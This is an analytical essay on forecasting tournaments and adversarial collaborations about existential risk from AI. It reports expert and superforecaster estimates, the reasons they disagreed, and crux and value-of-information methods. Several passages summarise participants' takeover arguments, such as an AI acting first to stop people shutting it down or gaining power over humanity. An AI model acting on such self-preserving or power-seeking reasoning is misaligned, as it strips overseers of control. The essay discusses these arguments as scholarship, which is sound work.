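|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
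| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

Specialists and superforecasters differed by 2.6 percentage points on the probability of extinction from AI, compared with about half a point for nuclear war. The ratios were similar. The AI specialists' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear specialists' was about seven times. The ratio matters in a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies the probability by the damage, so an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in the result. A government that wants to keep every risk below 1% would care more about percentage points, and would act on the specialists' AI estimate but on neither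 of the nuclear ones.

The biological forecasts are harder to compare because FRI asked for them only once, in a survey after the tournament, and participants did not debate them as they debated AI. FRI had left the questions out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas. The superforecasters put the probability of a biological catastrophe at about 1.8% and of extinction at about 0.012%. FRI reports that the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest on AI and smallest on nuclear war, so the gap on biological risk falls between those two.

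Using the superforecasters' forecasts rather than the experts' can change a practical conclusion. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which examines whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, treats the XPT as the best available source on future biological catastrophes. Karger notes that many of the paper's results depend on which group's forecasts are used.

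The two groups nearly agreed on asteroids and similar dangers, for which there is a usable historical rate. This suggests that the experts were not simply exaggerating every small probability, since they would then have exaggerated this one too. The groups disagreed where they had to rely on judgment, which is also where an interest or a shared assumption can most influence a forecast.

People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This also counts against the simplest explanation based on stakes, that people exaggerate AI risk to promote their own field, since they would have no reason to do the same for a rival field. Karger thinks participants may differ in how fragile they believe the world is, or may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, but says the data can't separate real connections between risks from general optimism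 or pessimism. Belonging to a movement that worries about all of these risks could produce the same pattern.

### Where the disagreement about AI came from

The groups disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what would follow. The experts expected advanced AI, defined by a list of many abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% or 3% chance.

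A survey after the tournament tested the role of timing more directly. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. If the groups had disagreed mainly about when such AI would arrive, their estimates should have moved close together. But the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, and the gap in percentage points grew. Only about 23 AI experts answered, and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

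The teams' written summaries, condensed in Hadshar's post, indicate what they argued about instead. Those who thought extinction unlikely said that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They expected people to regulate dangerous systems or refuse to give them control of anything critical. The other side replied that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, that an AI might act first to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once. These claims are more about institutions and motives than about software, and a forecaster's record on oil prices is weak evidence of their ability to judge such claims.

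Superforecasters also considered AI risk important, despite giving it a low probability. FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey afterwards, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when FRI asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They may have thought AI safety was short of money at the time, even though they considered the danger smaller than the experts did.

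### Four months of debate changed few minds

The persuasion part of the tournament mostly failed. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The median forecasts for AI extinction moved closer together during the tournament, but persuasion may not have been the cause. Before the participants talked to each other, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio between the medians fell less, from 12 to about 8. Karger says the change is statistically significant only if each forecast is treated as independent, and forecasts from people who had spent months on the same teams weren't independent.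 News during those months could also have moved the experts' forecasts.

A simpler reason for caution is that only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median is the fifteenth-highest estimate. If a few people near the middle lower their estimates, the median can halve even though nearly everyone else's estimates stay the same. Dropout could have a similar effect. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. Karger regards this as a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their forecasts, but doubts that it distorted the final forecasts much, because those who stayed changed little and those who left probably wouldn't have changed much either.

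Both groups lowered their estimates, which moved the experts towards the superforecasters and the superforecasters slightly further from where the experts had begun. This is consistent with the experts having learned something from the debate, but it isn't evidence that the superforecasters learned from the experts.

Karger and colleagues (2025) argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the prospect of an embarrassing score was more distant. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

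This explanation is plausible, and it describes the kind of motivated reasoning that tournaments are supposed to discourage, but both findings could also have arisen without it. An unbiased forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate would forecast modest changes by 2024 and drastic ones by 2100. Karger makes a similar point in the interview when he says that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. And if people generally expect others to share their views, as the Bayesian truth serum assumes, someone who sincerely believed 20% would overestimate what others said.

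### The best predictors of other people's forecasts were less worried

FRI paid participants for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, one of the tournament's most quoted findings. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. The medians of the two top groups were within a factor of three of each other.

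If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting events, there is reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar cites some evidence of this link for short-run questions but says nobody knows whether it holds for long-run ones. The top fifth of experts also consisted of only five people.

A high score may also mostly reflect membership in the group being predicted. Superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar's post acknowledges, superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew their friends' opinions. The same objection doesn't quite apply to the finding for experts, but an expert who already shared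 the superforecasters' view could have predicted them well just by assuming that they agreed.

### Participants' objections and FRI's replies

Several participants thought the debate had been too poor to show whether debate works. Damien Laird wrote that he had often changed his mind in conversation, but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. The participant, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, lost motivation as the months went on.

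Karger followed the discussions as they happened and agrees that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one exchange, an expert relied on Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. Karger replies that critics can say of any study that people should have tried harder, and that experts and superforecasters had never put as much effort into a study of these risks. Both points may be true, but neither does much to answer Laird's objection, which was more about the format than the hours spent. Karger accepts part of that objection and says FRI should have asked fewer questions and given the arguments more structure.

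FRI reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If people disagreed only because most of them had skimmed the discussion, those who read and wrote the most should have converged.

Peter McCluskey, who also took part, objected that few participants had expertise in machine learning. FRI's procedure allowed this, since applicants could qualify through publications about AI without having built an AI system. Karger concedes that recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and that the experts were probably younger than the word "expert" suggests. He would have preferred to draw them from a defined population, as Katja Grace does for her surveys by starting from lists of computer science authors. Technical knowledge probably mattered for some questions, since FRI later found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. It is less clear that such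 knowledge matters for judging whether governments would regulate dangerous AI in time.

Scott Alexander raised a related worry, that many of the forecasters didn't know the arguments for AI risk well. The team summaries include most of the standard arguments, including that an AI might improve itself or resist being shut down. But some team members may not have encountered those arguments in a form they would take seriously.

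Selection could also have distorted the results in either direction. One reader suggested that an expert who agrees to spend months debating extinction with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for extinction. Joining was less unusual for superforecasters, who already entered forecasting tournaments. Karger suggests that, conversely, the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Superforecasters who declined because they saw no danger would have lowered their group's median further. Karger is less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys may have drawn on the same kind of people.

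### Which objections a follow-up could test

The complaint about effort is the easiest to test, because an organiser can have fewer people spend much longer on a single risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in 2023 with 22 participants who argued only about AI. Testing Laird's complaint would need a different experiment, in which the organiser randomly assigned some pairs of opponents to video calls and others to comment threads, and compared how far each pair's views moved.

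To test for unfamiliarity with the arguments, an organiser could ask each side to state the other's case before forecasting and have the other side grade it. If superforecasters who passed gave the same estimates as those who failed, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for their low estimates. A larger panel of AI specialists would show whether people who build AI systems give different estimates from people who write about them. The reader who suspected that openness played a role proposed giving every participant a personality test and recruiting university researchers from unrelated fields for comparison.

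The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number to fit the scale they were shown.

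Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed percentages, which most people use for everyday events like elections, and thought the change to odds had mattered by itself. Another thought the list of rare events had anchored people to tiny numbers. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the first reader answered that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

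As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One short survey would be enough, with some participants answering in percentages, some in odds, and some in odds with the list. If the experts' 3% dropped to one in 50,000 when they answered in odds, the form of the question would have influenced the original figure more than their knowledge of AI did.

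## Adversarial collaboration: the procedure, its record and the 2023 study of AI risk

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's full report on its 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the usual protocol for an adversarial collaboration. Each side first shows that it can state the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree in advance which data would move each of them towards the other, and they usually publish the results together. The 2022 tournament put superforecasters and experts on the same teams but didn't require either of the first two steps.

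For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Some recommended writing everything down in an agreement that works "almost as a contract", and one group had promised to publish whichever side the results favoured. Under Kahneman's protocol, participants also accept beforehand that the initial study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another experiment.

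That last rule deals with the habit of explaining away unfavourable results, which Kahneman describes from his own marriage in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman designed experiments, and Treisman agreed in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The results were as he had predicted, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why they fitted her view. When Treisman designed a test of his theory and the result contradicted it, he did the same.

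Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people can't easily see how their theory could produce the unwelcome result, so they concede that it would count against them. Once they know the result, they only have to find a small change to the theory that allows for it. He therefore expected that opponents would go back on their commitments in good faith and that few would change their minds.

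### What opponents have achieved elsewhere

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration nearly settled the dispute. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising, by about the same amount with each doubling of income. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and found the levelling off only among the least happy 20% of people. In that group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness rose with income only up to $100,000. Among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. The joint paper acknowledges that neither side had anticipated in its earlier study how the spread of happiness changes with income.

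The opponents' agreement didn't make their joint finding secure. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the opponents took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 paper instead of estimating it from the data. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the data can't show what more money would do for an unhappy person. Opponents have less reason to look for faults in a compromise that suits them both than in each other's claims. Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper by Killingsworth and colleagues warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.

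A much larger project tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, largely through the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, registered pass and fail criteria that proponents of both theories had accepted. Neutral teams then used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects and letters, each shown for up to 1.5 seconds.

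Both theories passed some tests and failed important ones. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as people saw the picture, but they did so only briefly. The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict, and the theorists added their own interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace proponents have since published a separate interpretation of the data. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. They could do so without dishonesty because, as Ferrante and colleagues note, a theorist can keep a theory's mathematical core and change the claim about where in the brain it applies.

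In a third case the opponents agreed about the data but not about what it meant. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested whether conservatives hold their political beliefs more rigidly than liberals. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research and found only one that every adversary accepted, how far people change a belief after reading evidence. In two studies with 6,181 participants, people who were one standard deviation more conservative shifted their ratings by about one point less on a scale from −100 to 100. Adversaries who thought conservatives more rigid could cite the direction of this effect, while those who saw no difference could cite its size. The team had deliberately not set in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

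The survey by Isch and colleagues suggests that these outcomes are typical. About 34% of the scholars reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. None thought the results fitted the opponent's theory better than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. The researchers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Most of the scholars still rated the work above their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. Those ratings are probably too favorable, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished.

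So far, adversarial collaboration has been better at producing careful data than at changing participants' minds. Kahneman didn't count this as failure, because onlookers can see which theory fits the results poorly even when its author can't. But onlookers can only make that judgment if the collaboration has produced results.

### How the 2023 study worked

FRI ran its collaboration on AI risk from 1 April to 31 May 2023 to find out why the two sides in the 2022 tournament had disagreed so strongly about AI. It recruited 22 people, who worked only on that subject.

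Eleven participants were "skeptics", who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 were "concerned" participants, whom FRI expected to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the two groups didn't simply differ in forecasting ability.

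The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is so strict that it would not be met if AI killed 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt civilisation over the next few thousand years.

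Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disputes and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. The calls partly addressed Laird's complaint that people rarely change their minds in slow comment threads. But everyone had them, so the study can't show whether they worked better than the forum.

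Four calls would have taken each participant only about four hours, but the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

FRI also put more effort into informing the skeptics than the concerned. It asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent skeptical reading for the concerned group. The study was therefore a good test of whether superforecasters gave low estimates because they were uninformed, as some critics suggested after FRI published the tournament's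 results in July 2023. It was a weaker test of other readers' suspicion that people who worry about AI spend too much time with people who agree with them.

### Neither group moved far

The forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows.

| Group | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
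| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the change in the medians as mild convergence. The gap shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, about a fifth. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one made a change only to correct a typing error.

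The final medians were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group, or odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, moving from the first to the second would require evidence about 208 times as likely to turn up if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the skeptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%. The most and least worried members of the concerned group were more than 50 percentage points apart, and the highest final forecast among the skeptics was 20,000 times the lowest. Some participants therefore disagreed more with members of their own group than with their nearest opponent, at least when measured either in percentage points or as a ratio.

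### Most of the movement came from outside the debate

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. If the debate had no effect and each of the six was equally likely to move either way, the chance of all six moving down would be 1 in 64, which suggests a real shift. But this calculation assumes that they moved independently, and they were all reading the same news. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public had begun to take notice.

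Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a public statement that leading figures in the field had just signed and a change in public attitudes that made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which now seemed likely in at least the European Union and the United States.

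Those three reductions add up to 38 percentage points. The concerned group's mean fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total across its 11 members. So roughly three quarters of the fall came from people who attributed their changes to events in the world, and the participant who halved their forecast accounts for more than half of it. The third participant's change may be partly due to the project, though, since it came from reflection as well as news.

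Of the other three, one had gained a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which sounds like the result of an argument. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The third gave no explanation.

People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these accounts deserve some caution. A control group would have helped. FRI could have asked similar people for forecasts in April and June, without any debate in between, and compared the changes. But with only 11 people in each group, a modest effect of debate would still have been hard to detect.

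The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), covers two studies and draws a blunter conclusion. Its abstract reports that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates, and it doesn't mention convergence. That seems the better summary, given how little of the movement can be traced to the debate.

### Misunderstanding explains little of the gap

Eight weeks of contact did little to bring the groups closer. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each on the project, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, both during it and in surveys afterwards. The skeptics did most of the reading and still ended at 0.12%, which makes it hard to attribute superforecasters' low estimates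 to not having had the problem explained to them.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, however, that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the first item on the concerned group's own list of main arguments. That argument was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely.

The omission matters because a forecast can depend heavily on which outcome the forecaster thinks requires a long chain of events. Suppose one forecaster thinks survival requires ten independent things to go right, each with a 97% chance. The probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Suppose another thinks extinction requires ten independent things to happen, each with a 50% chance. The probability that they all happen is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two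 groups' starting medians, and the second is low even though that forecaster thinks each step towards extinction is as likely as not.

Both calculations are unreliable because the steps probably aren't independent. If AI became far more capable than people, several of the steps towards extinction might become likely at once, and multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would understate the risk. A society competent enough to get one safeguard right would probably get others right too, which makes the first calculation too pessimistic. Two people could restate each other's arguments perfectly and still disagree about which of these pictures to start from. Asking people to restate an opponent's view therefore tests whether they know the argument, but not whether they have tried reasoning from it.

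### The groups expected similar dangers at different times

Questions that would resolve by 2030 accounted for little of the disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked further ahead. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, though people often assume they disagree about this. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%.

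They disagreed about what would come next. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking within the century, but they expected people to stay in charge for about 350 years after that.

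Some skeptics explained that an AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans. Those reasons could justify a delay of decades, but not obviously one of centuries. FRI lists the gap among its open questions. Some skeptics may have had no detailed picture of those centuries and chosen a late date to express doubt.

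The groups came closest to agreeing on a question that covered more outcomes and a longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was, within the next 1,000 years, to cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The *Risk Analysis* abstract gives the same range and reports that the groups' differences shrank as the time horizon moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

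This is the study's most surprising result, but the thousand-year question covers a much longer period than the original one and also counts outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe. Another of FRI's questions kept the 2100 deadline but was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The ratio between the medians was 32, compared with well over 100 on the original question, but the gap in percentage points was larger. Counting catastrophes that leave survivors therefore didn't bring the groups together when the deadline was still 2100. The longer period probably explains much of the convergence on the thousand-year question, although the question about deaths left out low well-being.

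A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. They put the probability that most of humanity would die by 2100 at 1%, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%. They may have expected the danger to rise later, which would fit their answer of 2450, or they may have assigned most of the 30% to milder harms.

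It is unclear how much comfort to take from this agreement. Nobody has a record of accuracy on thousand-year forecasts, and someone might say 30% simply because they have no idea what the world will look like in 2700. Several participants stressed their uncertainty, including a skeptic who called such long-term forecasts very unreliable.

The difference in timing matters in practice even if both groups are right that the danger is real. People who expect humanity to lose control in 2045 have about two decades to prevent it, while those who expect it in 2450 can leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more about the technology. Yet many skeptics didn't conclude that the work could wait. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

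Rosenberg and colleagues report that, besides the timing of far more capable AI, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Teams in the 2022 tournament had argued about much the same things, so the 2023 study made the disagreement clearer but found few new reasons for it.

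### Whether the groups have different worldviews

The last explanation is that the groups disagreed about things more basic than AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that when humans arrived as a more intelligent species, they drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, usually without meaning to. They thought AI might do the same to humans.

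Both groups argue from history, but they chose different precedents. The skeptics' precedent is every past technology, none of which has ended humanity, but none of those technologies could make its own plans. Extinct mammals are a closer precedent in that respect, because humans can plan, but mammoths did not design humans and could not test them beforehand.

FRI also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. One reader of FRI's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

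Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions and not from the people. Someone who predicts a break with the past needs several steps to explain why the past is a poor guide, whereas a prediction that things will go on as before can rest on the record alone. On this account, the skeptics would also produce long arguments if they had to defend an unprecedented claim.

A third reader accepted the point but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter why people make them. The reader added that the concerned group had more reason to be biased. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The reader concluded that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting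 records and little at stake should count against it.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that superforecasters are good judges of this kind of question, and their records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years. They also had more at stake than the reader allows, because superforecasters know each other and share a reputation for resisting dramatic claims. Kahneman thought that in politics and religion people believe what those they love and trust believe, without consciously deciding to conform. That could apply as easily to forecasters as to AI safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants on both sides would be strongly influenced if their own peers changed their minds.

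Personality may also play a part. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and were quicker to communicate by email, which led FRI to wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. FRI gave no personality tests, and there are more mundane explanations. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI, and spring 2023 was a busy time in the field.

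The worldview explanation is easier to test than most claims about AI risk. FRI suggests checking whether the same people also differ in how much they trust multi-step arguments in other debates, and whether that trust goes with better or worse forecasting. A researcher could give both groups long arguments about past events whose outcomes they didn't know, and see which group was fooled more often. Until somebody does this, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

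### A collaboration without an experiment

The participants in the 2023 study didn't persuade each other, which isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. The study was unusual in having no data that could test their claims. Killingsworth and Kahneman could reanalyse survey data on happiness, and the consciousness researchers could check brain scans for a burst of activity, but the participants in FRI's study had only arguments and forecasts of events that hadn't happened yet. They agreed on some questions whose answers by 2030 would shift their views, but none of those had an answer in 2023.

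The opponents also had less control over what FRI published. In the projects on income, consciousness and political rigidity, people from the opposing camps co-wrote the final papers. FRI's staff wrote the 2023 report under their own names and gave the participants aliases. They did show participants the results when they could, and took suggestions about how to describe the disagreement. Anonymity probably made it easier for participants to change their minds without embarrassment, but it also means no public figure from either side has signed the findings.

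Named opponents signed a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. They wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a very advanced level, and that it would not be normal if it reached that level soon.

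That resembles the format Kahneman used with the psychologist Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. After six or seven years they agreed on the conditions under which such intuition deserves trust, though they still disagreed about how much they liked it. Readers can use a statement of this kind to see which points they needn't argue about, and it takes far less work than a two-month study. But its authors chose which points to include, and they could leave out any on which one side would have had to give way. The agreement about very advanced AI also leaves a lot unresolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of six when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

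## Cruxes: agreeing in advance on what would change each side's mind

A joint statement records what opponents already agree on. In its 2023 study, FRI also used cruxes to try to find out what might later bring the skeptics and the concerned group closer. For each crux, participants wrote down in advance how much a given answer would change their forecast of an existential catastrophe.

### From 250 ideas to four questions

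Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and also considered suggestions from AI experts whom FRI was interviewing for another project. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions and asked for quick forecasts, allowing ten minutes for each. This produced 33 questions, all about events by 2030. Three seemed good enough to ask again with more careful wording and about an hour for each forecast. FRI did the same with a fourth question, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070.

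The public data set behind the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, contains three numbers from each participant for each crux. They are the participant's probability of catastrophe at the time (p), the probability that the crux would happen (c), and the probability of catastrophe if it did (y). FRI didn't ask for the probability of catastrophe if the crux failed to happen (n), because the other three numbers determine it. Since p has to equal cy + (1 − c)n,

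n = (p − cy)/(1 − c).

A forecaster might put the risk at 20% now, give a crux a 35% chance of happening, and expect to move to 28% if it happens. If it doesn't happen, they should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

The formula also reveals inconsistent forecasts. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, gives a crux a 10% chance of happening, and says they would raise their estimate to 50% if it did. The last two answers imply a risk of at least 5%, so their n comes out negative. FRI asked people to revise answers like this. Out of 647 sets of forecasts, it dropped six that remained incoherent and seven more that implied complete certainty.

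Writing these numbers down works much like pre-registration, in which scientists publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Kahneman and Treisman could each explain away an unwelcome result within minutes of seeing it. One skeptic in the study, whom FRI calls Gus, wrote that a particular finding about AI would raise his or her estimate from 0.5% to 5%. If that finding appears by 2030, Gus can still explain it away, but FRI will be able to ask why the estimate didn't rise as predicted.

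The parallel with pre-registration is loose, though. A scientist registers an experiment in which little else changes, while Gus will have seen seven years of other news by 2030 and may have a good reason for not changing his mind. One scholar also told Isch and colleagues that whether participants change their minds is the wrong thing to ask about an adversarial collaboration, because scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. That objection is fair when onlookers have an experiment to judge, but FRI's participants had no experiment, so their beliefs were most of the data.

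### Value of information

A crux is useful to someone if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would move them a long way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had complained that people dismiss qualities like this as unmeasurable. FRI's measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how far the person should expect their later forecast to diverge from their present one. For a present forecast p and a later forecast q, the divergence is

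D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the improvement in log score that someone who has come to believe q should expect from reporting q instead of p. VOI averages it over the two possible answers:

VOI = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p).

With base-10 logarithms, D in the example above is 0.00797 if the crux happens and 0.00267 if it doesn't. The VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

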